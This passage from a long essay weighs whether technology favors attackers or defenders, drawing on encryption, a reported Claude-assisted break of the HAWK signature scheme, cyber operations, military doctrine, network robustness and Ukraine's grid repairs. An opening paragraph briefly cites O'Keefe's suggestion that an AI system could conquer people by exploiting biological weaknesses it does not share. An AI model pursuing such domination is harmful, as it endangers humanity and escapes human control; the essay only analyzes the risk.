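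The equilibrium argument also assumes that protection is available for less than the loss it would prevent, which Bostrom and Nielsen doubt for some inventions, and that defenders have time to adopt it. A country that loses one president can protect the next, but people can't adjust to a loss that kills everyone. O'Keefe makes this point about conquest, noting that a brief period of offense dominance was enough to destroy many societies, and that it didn't help them if their conquerors later had to defend themselves. He adds that an AI system might be able to exploit human biological weaknesses it didn't share, and so have less need to defend itself.

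Technology that speeds up both sides can still favor the attacker if part of the defense stays slow. Suppose an attack takes a month to prepare and a defense takes two weeks, one of which officials spend making a decision. If everything except the decision becomes ten times faster, the attack takes three days and the defense takes nearly eight. One person who replied to Tabarrok thought such fixed delays might explain how AI could favor attackers despite the historical record, but wasn't sure.

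### Knowing enough, in time

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic about what defenders can discover. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they know how. For example, no law of physics forbids making a sick person healthy, so nearly every disease has a possible cure. Deutsch concludes that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge, a claim he calls the principle of optimism.

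Persson and Savulescu emphasize how few of the possible arrangements of matter are good for us. Deutsch can accept that and still deny that nature favors destruction, because people look for explanations instead of searching the arrangements at random, and an explanation can lead them straight to a rare arrangement such as a vaccine. But Nielsen observes that explanations can lead people to dangerous inventions in the same way, so the argument doesn't by itself favor either side.

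Deutsch argues that the balance favors protection because open societies produce the most knowledge. An open society lets people propose new ideas and criticize old ones, and its most important institutions are those that detect and correct errors. Closed societies suppress criticism, so they keep their mistakes for longer. If the enemies of open societies are mostly closed societies or isolated groups, open societies should discover protections faster than their enemies discover ways around them. The argument is weaker against enemies who can use what open societies publish, because they don't need to make discoveries as quickly and may need only one published result.

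Deutsch allows that the knowledge may arrive too late. When people try to improve something and fail, he writes, it is always "because we did not know enough, in time." His principle is that any evil can be eliminated unless the laws of physics forbid doing so in the time and with the resources available. Someone who believed in black balls could agree with that. If an invention could destroy civilization within a week, it might be impossible for anyone to build a defense in that time, even though a defense was possible in principle.

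Deutsch illustrates optimism with an old story about a condemned prisoner who gains a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner explains that a lot can happen in a year, since the king might die or the horse might talk. The prisoner might also think of something nobody has imagined. All of these possibilities depend on the reprieve, and the prisoner's ingenuity would be worth much less if the execution were the next morning.

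Knowing what to do may not be enough either. In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), a debate with Deutsch, the astrophysicist Martin Rees said he was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. A government can understand a danger and still fail to pay for protection or agree on it with other governments.

### Keys that are easier to make than to guess

Some protections already exist and are extraordinarily cheap. The clearest case is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a secret number, and its length is measured in bits, the ones and zeros that make it up. An attacker without the key can try every possible number, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average the attacker must try half of them:

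2ⁿ ÷ 2 = 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts

Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker can test a billion billion keys a second. An 80-bit key would take about a week to find, and an 81-bit key would take two weeks. A 128-bit key would take more than five trillion years.

Lengthening an encryption key adds far less work for the user than for an attacker. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in repeated rounds. It uses 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the length of the key, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Going from the shortest key, 128 bits, to the longest, 256 bits, adds four rounds, or roughly 40% more work for the user, but multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 2¹²⁸, which is more than 300 trillion trillion trillion.

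In encryption, the counting behind the entropy argument helps the defender, because there are vastly more wrong keys than right ones and the attacker needs the right one. The advantage depends on the attacker's goal, though, since someone who only wants to deprive the owner of a file can delete it without finding the key.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported a better method against HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one researcher and a version of Claude found the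 attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half, which reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. In the example above, the attacker needed more than five trillion years to find a 128-bit key but would need about nine seconds to find a 64-bit one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic says larger versions remain impractical to attack.

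The work needed to break HAWK still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so doubling the key size would restore the original level of security. In that sense the defender's advantage survived. But HAWK's main appeal was that it was more efficient than its rivals, and longer keys would have removed much of that appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. An earlier candidate, SIKE, fared worse. Anthropic recalls that researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop.

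The HAWK case also supports Deutsch's view of open societies. HAWK's designers had published it so that other people could look for mistakes, and somebody found one before anyone was relying on HAWK, so the mistake did no harm. However, a hostile government could have spent the same $100,000 and kept the result secret. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

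The same post expresses more confidence in ciphers like AES, whose designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle. Claude also improved an attack on AES, but only on a version with 7 rounds instead of 10, and even that attack is far beyond what anyone could carry out. Digital signatures and other public-key systems rest on a few neatly structured mathematical problems. Few people have studied some of these problems closely, and nobody has proved that they lack shortcuts. Even if the mathematics is sound, an attacker like Paddy can look for a bug in the software that uses it, unless defenders have reached saturation, meaning they cover nearly every point of the attack surface.

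Distance may also favor defenders, at least in space. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart. By the time a laser beam arrives, the attacker's information about the target is five million years old, so anything that changes course at random is very hard to hit. Projectiles can steer, but the attacker must accelerate them to nearly the speed of light, while the defender only has to nudge them off course. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that Millidge underestimates how much laser beams spread. A beam of wavelength λ from a device of width D, fired over a distance L, makes a spot with a radius of about 1.22λL/D. Millidge supposes that devices thousands of kilometers wide could hit targets a few hundred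 kilometers across. At an infrared wavelength of one micrometer, the spot would be millions of kilometers across, and narrowing it to a radius of 300 kilometers would take a device about 100 million kilometers wide. (The critique's figure is at least a thousand times larger, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) Since the error overstated the laser's accuracy, correcting it supports Millidge's conclusion. But Millidge expects defenders to have a much smaller advantage in wars between neighboring solar systems, and thinks planets would be easy targets even from another galaxy because their orbits are predictable.

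### Building the protection first

If some technologies help defenders more than attackers, people can try to develop those first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of this approach, which he calls defensive acceleration. The Course Correct criticizes how people apply the idea but sets out the case for it. Developers usually make a technology safer by releasing an early version and fixing what goes wrong. That is too dangerous when the first failure could be a catastrophe, and a new technology's effects are hard to predict, so it makes sense to have protections ready in advance. For example, regulating every machine that makes DNA may be difficult, but if everyone could easily get vaccines and treatments, starting a pandemic would be much harder, and potential attackers might not bother to try.

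Defenses built in advance directly address the problem of time, because nobody has to develop them while an attack is under way. But somebody must pay for them before any attack has occurred to prove the need, and must guess correctly what kind of attack to prepare for.

The Course Correct's main worry is that a defense against one enemy can help another. In its invented world, the ratio of attacker's to defender's spending was 3 when the plains country attacked the mountain country and 1/6 the other way round. Multiplying the two gives a combined figure for the pair:

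3 × 1/6 = 1/2

A figure below 1 means both countries have a comparative advantage in attacking. Suppose the plains country builds enormous walls along its borders, so that the mountain country has to match its spending. The combined figure rises to 3 × 1 = 3, and both now have a comparative advantage in defending.

But the third country, which has the exposed coast, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It has not yet used the weapon against the plains country, because the disease would have spread back across the border and the coastal country could not afford to protect its own people. The walls make the disease much less likely to spread back. They therefore make the plains country safer from invasion but more exposed to an epidemic, and The Course Correct suggests that an alliance with the coastal country might have been a better solution.

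## The case that skill and goals matter more than physics

Some scholars doubt that physical facts alone can give either attackers or defenders the advantage. They accept that a bridge is easier to destroy than to build and that software is full of flaws. But two armies with the same weapons can get very different results, and the same attacker may find one goal easy and another nearly impossible.

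The opposite opinion is especially common in computer security. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, describes a growing consensus among American military leaders and policymakers that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. The political scientist Keir Lieber (2014) reports in *The Offense-Defense Balance and Cyber Warfare* that one analyst's model of hardware, software and staff costs favored attackers by 132 to 1. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), researchers also seem to lean toward offense but have reached no consensus.

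### Getting in and doing damage

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues against sweeping claims of this kind. She accepts the probability argument that Anderson made with Paddy and Brian, but finding a flaw is only one part of an operation. She holds that the cost of the whole operation depends mainly on how complicated each side's goal is and how well that side manages complicated technology.

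Defenders usually have a more complicated goal than attackers, because they have to keep a whole system running and keep intruders out, while attackers often want something simple, such as a copy of some files. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton concludes that the apparent offensive advantage comes mostly from attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management. If so, the advantage should shrink when attackers pursue harder goals.

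Suppose a factory spends $10 million on computer security (the figures are invented). An intruder who only wants to read the office email can get an even chance of success for $100,000. An intruder who wants to halt production for a month needs $50 million, because that requires knowing how the machines work and how the staff would respond. The ratio-for-success is

10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for reading the email

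10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 for halting production

The first intruder has an enormous advantage and the second is at a clear disadvantage, even though both face the same factory, computers and security staff.

Slayton gives a reason to expect such a gap. Engineers pass on much of what they know about industrial machinery without writing it down, so attackers can't steal it from a computer and need spies on the ground, who are expensive and may get caught. Her main case is Stuxnet, an American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Smythe also separates operations by their goals, arguing that attempts to degrade an enemy's systems favor the defender, unlike espionage or brief disruption.

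However, attackers with simple goals can still do a lot of harm. In Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), the reviewer Nina Kollars contrasts Stuxnet with Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices such as digital cameras. In October 2016, Mirai overwhelmed a company that routes internet traffic and disrupted service for thousands of other companies. A security journalist traced Mirai to a fight over customers who played the computer game Minecraft. Few groups could have built Stuxnet, but Mirai took much less skill because its users wanted only temporary disruption.

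It also matters whether an attacker needs one particular target. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) writes that he regularly says attack is easier than defense online, but he thinks the two are more balanced in operations by governments. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the post, offered one explanation. Criminals don't mind how many attempts fail as long as a few make money, whereas a government that fails against a unique target has wasted everything it spent. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, a criminal who tries 1,000 companies can expect to get into about ten, while a spy who needs one particular company will probably get nothing.

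### Skill, and what the target is worth

Slayton argues that information technology is inseparable from the skills people need to create, use and adapt it. Attackers and defenders need similar skills, since one of the best ways to protect a system is to try to break into it. More skilled people on either side can achieve the same goal with fewer resources. Good organizations also help by checking software for common errors before release, scanning for new flaws and installing updates.

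This is only a partial answer to Anderson. Brian already had far more expertise and time than Paddy and still lost. Good management would help Brian if it removed flaws by the thousand, as Anderson's improved compiler would, or if it caught Paddy after he broke in but before he found the list of informers.

Slayton also wants the balance to reflect what each side stands to gain, so she proposes comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's benefit minus cost. In the earlier bridge example, an attacker facing $16 million of guarding had to spend $64 million for an even chance of success. If wrecking the bridge is worth $100 million to the attacker, the attack isn't worth trying:

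0.5 × $100 million − $64 million = −$14 million

If it is worth $200 million, the attacker expects a net gain of $36 million. The ratio-for-success is 0.25 either way. Keeping value separate from the balance seems clearer, because value affects whether someone will pay for an attack, not how much the attack costs. But Slayton is right that costs alone can't predict who will attack. She found that the United States, Israel and Iran all seemed to value the fate of Iran's nuclear program far more than anything they spent on Stuxnet or on defending against it.

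In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, and thought researchers could learn more from databases of many incidents and from war games, which might show how likely an operation is to succeed. Slayton answered in her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that Stuxnet deserves study because many states want to do what it did, and that war games don't produce the necessary data. She had asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts it took to break in, a figure much like the one Lynn-Jones had hoped army exercises could supply. The organizers didn't count attempts because counting would have distracted the participants, and they thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data anyway.

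The lack of measurements is also a problem for Slayton's theory. If we judge a defender's skill only by whether the defense held, we can blame every successful attack on poor management. To test the theory, somebody has to rate defenders' skill before an attack.

### How armies survive modern weapons

The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes a similar case about land war. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts how he sorts earlier explanations of victory into three groups, which credit larger numbers, better technology, or "force employment", the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses what it has. Some technological explanations hold that the weapons of a period favor all attackers or all defenders. Others hold that the state with the better weapons wins whether it attacks or defends. To show that offense dominates, a physical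 asymmetry would have to favor attackers whoever they were.

Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, applied the idea of force employment to the balance between attack and defense. *Military Power* (Biddle, 2004) develops this idea into a general theory of battle, in which we can't explain who wins from numbers or technology without also knowing how each side used its forces.

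By the First World War, machine guns and artillery could quickly kill soldiers who crossed open ground in large groups. Biddle argues that the most successful armies since 1917–18 have been those that mastered a set of methods for surviving such firepower, which he calls the modern system. It works roughly like this:

1. Soldiers move behind cover, which stops bullets, and use concealment, which keeps the enemy from seeing them.
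2. They spread out, so that a single shell can hit only a few of them.
3. Small units choose their own routes, because a large formation can't fit behind the cover available.
4. While one unit moves, others fire at the enemy to make it keep its head down. This is called suppression.
5. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, so that each can deal with threats the others can't.

Defenders can use the same methods. Their commanders also arrange positions in depth, so that an attacker who breaks through the first line still faces others. They hold back reserves to send where they are needed. Both sides leave quiet stretches of the front thinly held to concentrate troops where it matters most.

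The modern system needs no special weapon, but it requires thorough training and junior leaders who can make their own decisions, which many armies have struggled to provide. The same shell does far more harm to troops standing together in the open than to troops spread out under cover. As weapons become deadlier, losses rise sharply for armies that expose themselves but only slightly for armies that use the modern system. That is why Biddle thinks force employment has become increasingly important since 1900. A review of *Military Power* published by Cambridge University Press (2005) interprets the claim more modestly, as meaning that force employment matters about as much as numbers and technology.

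Biddle's theory covers only conventional war, not guerrilla or nuclear conflict, so his evidence hardly bears on the kind of invention that worries Bostrom. The modern system also relies on the physical fact that soldiers can hide. Defence iQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) argued that technological advances since 2004 called for some reassessment of the theory. If sensors could find every hidden soldier, even superb training in concealment would be useless.

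### Misreading railroads, rifles and tanks

Theorists of the offense-defense balance have often used the simple rule that technologies that increase mobility favor attackers and those that increase firepower favor defenders. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) tested this rule on railroads, modern rifles and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons.

Lieber found that defenders could also use the mobility of railroads and tanks, which were expected to favor attackers. Trains can carry defenders to a threatened border as well as carry attackers across it. Austria and France had extensive railroads of their own, so Prussia's quick victories over them in 1866 and 1870–71 don't by themselves show that railroads helped attackers. Firepower didn't reliably protect defenders either, because attackers learned to take cover from it.

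Van Evera and Jervis, whom Lieber criticizes, also think that leaders misjudged technology. They argue that European leaders before 1914 expected attackers to win quickly, even though machine guns and artillery had made defense much stronger. Jervis wrote that if these leaders had understood their weapons, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Lieber doubts that such beliefs do much to cause wars, but accepts that technology can occasionally favor one side.

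Nuclear weapons show how much offense's advantage depends on the attacker's goal. Persson and Savulescu consider them the best evidence that harming is easier than benefiting, while Van Evera thinks they gave defenders "an overwhelming advantage". Both views can be right, because Persson and Savulescu are thinking of destruction and Van Evera of conquest. A state with nuclear weapons can easily destroy a rival's cities, but it has little hope of conquering a rival that could destroy its cities in return.

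Damon Coletta, in a review of Lieber's book *War and the Engineers*, objects that Lieber considers equipment apart from doctrine, whereas Van Evera considers them together. The tank favored attackers in 1940 if "the tank" includes the German methods of using it, but it's much less clear that the machine alone did. Lieber defends his narrower approach by arguing that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies soon learn to use it best. Coletta replies that some armies learn well before others, and points to the years of reorganization and experiment behind Germany's victories. Biddle's theory also depends on such differences lasting, which conflicts with Lieber's claim that powerful armies learn quickly.

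### What technology does to typical opponents

Glaser and Kaufmann accept that each pair of opponents has its own offense-defense balance and that geography affects it. But they propose working out the balance by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can, which separates the effects of skill and technology. Lieber also sees the need to separate them, noting that a quick victory may be due to the balance or simply to one side being far stronger or more skilled.

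In chess, White moves first and wins somewhat more often than Black when the players are equally good. A grandmaster will beat a beginner with either color, but moving first is still an advantage. Similarly, when a skilled army wins, the weapons may still have favored one side.

The invented figures below show how skill could matter more than technology even though technology still matters. In every case the defender spends $10 million, and the table lists how much an attacker must spend for an even chance of success.

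| Defender's skill | Before the new weapon | If the weapon halves every attacker's costs | If the weapon mainly hurts less skilled defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $2 million | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Typical | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Excellent | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million |

Before the new weapon arrives, attacking an excellent defender costs 50 times as much as attacking a poor one. The weapon cuts an attacker's costs by a factor of ten at most, so skill has the larger effect. But in the last two columns, a typical defender goes from an even contest to one in which the attacker needs only half as much money, which would matter a great deal to most defenders. So Glaser and Kaufmann's point holds even if Biddle is right that skilled armies can largely protect themselves from new weapons.

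Geography can also affect opponents whatever their skill. Good officers can plan a better sea crossing, but their troops still need ships. David Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that prospects for aggression depend on military technology together with geography, and one of his cases is the difficulty of attacking across water.

The strongest evidence that skill matters would be large differences in outcome between users of the same technology. The entropy, fragility and attack-surface arguments give no reason to expect such differences, since they apply to anything complex enough. Tabarrok's and Deutsch's arguments don't either, since they are about how defenders as a whole keep up over time. But if Slayton is right, two hospitals with the same software and similar budgets could fare very differently against the same criminals. If Biddle is right, the gap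 between skilled and unskilled armies should also widen as weapons become deadlier, as it does in the last column of the table.

Even a large gap in outcomes between two hospitals could come from a small difference in their defenses, because criminals may choose the one that looks easier to attack and leave the other alone. A fair test would compare defenders who faced similar attacks, using skill ratings made before the attacks.

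## Does the ease of breaking things set the cost of an attack?

Even if skill and goals often matter more than physics, the entropy and fragility arguments could still be right about how easy it is to wreck something unguarded. We can test part of each argument with arithmetic, and more with experiments on networks and evidence from Ukraine's four years of repairing its power grid under fire.

### The price of disorder

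Physicists have an exact formula for turning the number of an object's possible arrangements into its entropy:

S = k ln W

Here S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so a warm room is about 300 K.) If only one arrangement is possible, the entropy is zero, because ln 1 = 0.

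According to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy practically never falls in a system that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Putting something back in order therefore requires increasing the entropy of something else, which takes work. At temperature T, reversing an entropy increase of ΔS takes at least T × ΔS of work.

Suppose a wall contains a million numbered bricks and only one order is correct. Once somebody has scrambled them, they could be in any of 1,000,000! orders (1,000,000 × 999,999 × … × 1), a number with more than five million digits. Its logarithm is only about 12.8 million, though, so the least work that could restore the order is

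T × k ln(1,000,000!) ≈ 300 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 12.8 million ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

Lifting one brick by one meter takes about 25 joules, nearly 500 trillion times the minimum energy the second law requires to sort a million bricks. The law requires none to scramble them. Warming one brick by one degree adds tens of quadrillions of times more entropy than scrambling the whole million, so a wall standing in the sun has more entropy than the same bricks lying in a heap in the shade.

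The cost of building or wrecking something depends on the energy, knowledge and access it takes. The energy can be cheap, since lifting a million bricks by a meter takes about 7 kilowatt-hours, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. A wall made of them costs far more than that because somebody has to know where each brick goes and put it there.

A brick wall laid in mortar is much harder to knock down than one stacked dry, even though the bricks have the same number of possible orders in both. Height matters too, because a tall tower holds energy that a push in the right place can release, while a low mound doesn't. An attacker who knows about a crack needs less force, and one who can't get past a fence around the wall can't knock it down, however weak it is.

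Counting arrangements supports Persson and Savulescu's claim about accidents, for both bricks in a wall and books on a shelf. But an attacker acts deliberately, and needs only one broken arrangement that takes few resources to produce. A trillion others don't help the attacker unless one of them takes even fewer.

### How ordered things last

The second law doesn't stop defenders from preventing or repairing decay, because living things and machines are open systems. A human body takes in food and oxygen, uses about 100 watts to maintain itself, and gives off heat and waste that carry entropy away. The body stays orderly while the total entropy of the body and its surroundings rises, as the second law requires. A city does much the same when its crews replace worn pipes and cables.

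Persson and Savulescu are right that upkeep works only while supplies last, and an attacker can cut off those supplies. But the second law doesn't limit how long upkeep can continue. Whether a system survives depends on how quickly damage occurs, how quickly somebody repairs it, and how much the system can lose in the meantime.

### Two copies of every part

Spare parts let a system keep working during repairs. In Manheim's model, a system of 100 necessary parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, has only a 37% chance of getting through the year.

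Now suppose the owner installs a duplicate of every part, and the system stops only if both copies of some part fail. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, for each pair. The chance that the system gets through the year rises to

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Doubling the parts has made an unreliable system very reliable, as long as the two copies don't fail for the same reason.

The improvement is much smaller against an attacker who can choose which parts to destroy. Stopping the original system took one hit, and stopping the new one takes two, so the 100 extra parts force the attacker to make only one more hit. Adding a third copy of everything would take another 100 parts and again require just one more hit.

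An attacker who doesn't know which parts form pairs and destroys parts at random needs 17 hits to have a better than even chance of eliminating both copies of at least one part. Knowing the layout reduces that to two, so secrecy can help the defender more than another set of spares.

Spare parts also work much better if they are interchangeable. Suppose a system has 140 identical generators and needs any 100 of them. The owner has bought 40 spares, so an attacker must destroy 41 generators to cause a shortage. Choosing targets carefully doesn't help the attacker, because no generator matters more than another.

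The owner can also protect many parts at once. Suppose that the original system has 100 parts, and that each part costs $10,000 and so does each hit. Duplicating every part would cost the owner $1 million and raise the price of an attack from $10,000 to $20,000. If the same $1 million could instead buy a barrier around the whole system, and breaching it cost $3 million, the price of an attack would rise to just over $3 million. Everything else would then depend on the barrier, however, so the owner would have to be confident in it.

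### Random failures and chosen targets

The difference between random and chosen damage also appears in networks, where the parts aren't all equally important. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated both kinds of damage to two artificial networks. Each had 10,000 points, or nodes, joined by 20,000 links. In one, which they called exponential, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was scale-free, which means that the share of nodes with k links follows a power law:

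P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

In their model γ was 3, so nodes with twice as many links were one-eighth as common. Most nodes in such a network have very few links, and a small number of hubs have many.

The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, then measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of nodes didn't change that average, because nearly all of them had few connections. Removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In the exponential network, it hardly mattered which nodes the researchers removed, much as it doesn't matter which of 140 identical generators an attacker destroys.

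They also recorded how many nodes they had to remove before the network broke into small fragments, and repeated the test on a map of the internet and a sample of the web.

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the most connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential model | Breaks up at about 28% | Breaks up at about 28% |
| Scale-free model | Shrinks gradually, with no sudden break-up | Breaks up at about 18% |
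| Internet map (6,209 nodes) | Large core survives high losses | Breaks up at about 3% |
| Web sample (325,729 pages) | Large core survives high losses | Breaks up at about 6.7% |

These results support part of the fragility argument, since losing a few well-chosen parts can do far more harm than losing the same number by accident. But they contradict the premise that damage to any one part may stop the whole. Even the internet map, the most vulnerable of the four networks, fragmented only after losing nearly 190 of its most connected nodes. Albert and colleagues began from the observation that simple organisms often survive drastic interference from drugs or their environment.

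Food webs, which show which species eat which, behave similarly. In their review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási report calculations showing that food webs would stay connected until random losses reached about 95% of species. When researchers removed the most connected species first, the webs broke apart after losing about 20%. A connected web may still be in terrible condition, so connectedness is a generous test of survival.

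### Hubs at the edge

Later work cast doubt on how well the scale-free model describes real networks. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and other fields. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of scale-free structure, while 52% showed the weakest. Social networks were weakly scale-free at best, but a few technological and biological networks were strongly scale-free. The question remains open, since *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that many real networks are scale-free but that their limited size can hide the pattern from standard statistical tests.

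For attackers and defenders, however, the location of the hubs may matter more than the exact distribution of links. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, objected that counting each node's links doesn't show where the most connected nodes are. They examined Abilene, an American academic network that published detailed specifications of its equipment. None of the routers in its 11-city backbone was a hub. Routers with many connections existed only at the edge of the network, where losing one would have local effects.

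A router can process only so much data, so it can serve many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so engineers combine many users' traffic onto a small number of fast links. Routers in the core therefore carry heavy traffic but have few connections. Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks with the same distribution of links per node. The one built like Abilene could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with hubs at its center.

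The internet map in the 2000 experiment was also coarser than a map of routers. Each node stood for a whole network under one operator, such as an internet provider. A simulation can remove a node in one step, but an attacker would have to shut down all of the provider's equipment. The experiment measured how many nodes had to be removed, but not how much attackers would have to spend to remove them.

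A map isn't enough to predict how a power grid will fail, either. When a power line fails, its current redistributes across the network according to the laws of electricity and may overload equipment far away. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack simulated such cascades in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes.

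Losing ten random nodes cut off an average of 20% of the power that an area was using, compared with 72% for ten nodes chosen for their importance. Damage measured by how many generators each node could still reach was only moderately correlated with the size of the blackouts (a coefficient of 0.48). Some failures that barely affected how the nodes were connected caused very large blackouts.

In this case, a more realistic model still showed that choosing targets gives an attacker a large advantage. It also showed that accidents can do serious damage even when they disable only ten nodes, which is at most 3% of an area. But the simulation left out the cost of reaching the nodes and any repairs afterward. Knowing which substations matter most also helps defenders, because if a few matter far more than the rest, the owner doesn't have to protect them all equally. Hines and colleagues thought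 that defending the most important ones would probably be cost-effective.

### A grid that keeps coming back

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply, described in the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*, is a real-world test of what happens when the attacker chooses what to break. Russia knows the grid in detail because both countries inherited it from the Soviet Union, and it has used that knowledge to pick targets whose loss would do the most harm. In 2025 it attacked Ukraine's energy infrastructure about 4,500 times, and Ukrainian households went without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

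The following winter was worse. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, estimates that attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what had been available before the winter. Yet OSW concluded that Russia had again failed to paralyze the system. By the second half of March, there were some days when nobody's electricity was restricted.

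Spare capacity was one reason. Before 2022, according to the IEA, Ukraine had roughly 38 GW of generating capacity it could turn on when needed. When demand reached 18 GW in January 2026, it had lost so much of this capacity that it could supply only about 11 GW. It used rolling blackouts to spread the shortage and keep the whole grid from failing. Neighboring countries supplied about 20% of its electricity over the winter. Crews also repaired power plants, restoring 4 GW of the lost 9 GW by early April, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026).

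Ukraine has also begun to replace large plants with many small ones, like the interchangeable generators in the earlier example. The IEA reports that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generation but only 7% of its distributed generation, such as rooftop solar panels and small gas-fired units. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of small units, because some are too new to have faced many attacks and Russia had more reason to aim at big plants. But dispersal works partly by giving an attacker less reason to hit each target.

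### When repair takes a year

How long an attack's effects last depends heavily on what it breaks. OSW found that crews can usually repair drone damage within several hours to about half a day, because drones carry too little explosive to destroy large facilities. According to the Kyiv Independent, some replacement equipment takes up to a year to make. In February 2026 Russia destroyed the Darnytska heat and power plant in Kyiv, and about 1,100 apartment buildings permanently lost their heat supply. A 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid affected up to 225,000 customers, but according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the outage lasted only about three hours.

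A simple formula shows why repair time matters so much. If a part works for an average of U days between each repair and the next successful attack, and each repair takes R days, then the share of the time that it works is

U ÷ (U + R)

The table assumes that the next successful attack comes 30 days after each repair. The last column shows how many hits it would take to keep one part out of action for a year if the attacker struck again as soon as each repair was finished.

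| Repair time | Share of time working | Hits to keep it out for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 98% | 730 |
| 4 days | 88% | About 91 |
| 1 year | 8% | 1 |
| Repair impossible | 0% after the first hit | 1 |

Suppose each hit on a part costs the attacker $100,000. Keeping the part out of action for a year would cost $73 million if repairs took 12 hours, but only $100,000 if they took a year. The part might be equally easy to break in both cases. The owner of a bridge or a grid can therefore improve the offense-defense balance by storing spares and training repair crews, without making anything stronger.

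Compatible equipment can shorten repairs by months. According to the IEA, Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install immediately because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltage levels. Many other donated transformers needed further engineering work first. Austria's grid operator has standardized its large transformers on four designs, so one spare can be used in many places.

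But attackers can respond by targeting repairs. The IEA notes that Russia has increasingly struck the same site twice in quick succession, endangering repair workers, and that any restored capacity can be hit again. By November 2026, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector since September, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a British defense institute, told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage.

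Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* that repairs around Kyiv were taking four days and that only a third of Ukraine's transformers had protective shielding. New strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish fixing it. In early December, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*).

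The IEA reports that sandbags, concrete barriers and similar shielding roughly halve the damage from indirect hits. Few existing sites could survive a direct missile strike, because rebuilding them underground is slow and very expensive. Air defense can protect many sites at once, but OSW warned that Ukraine might run short of its only interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles.

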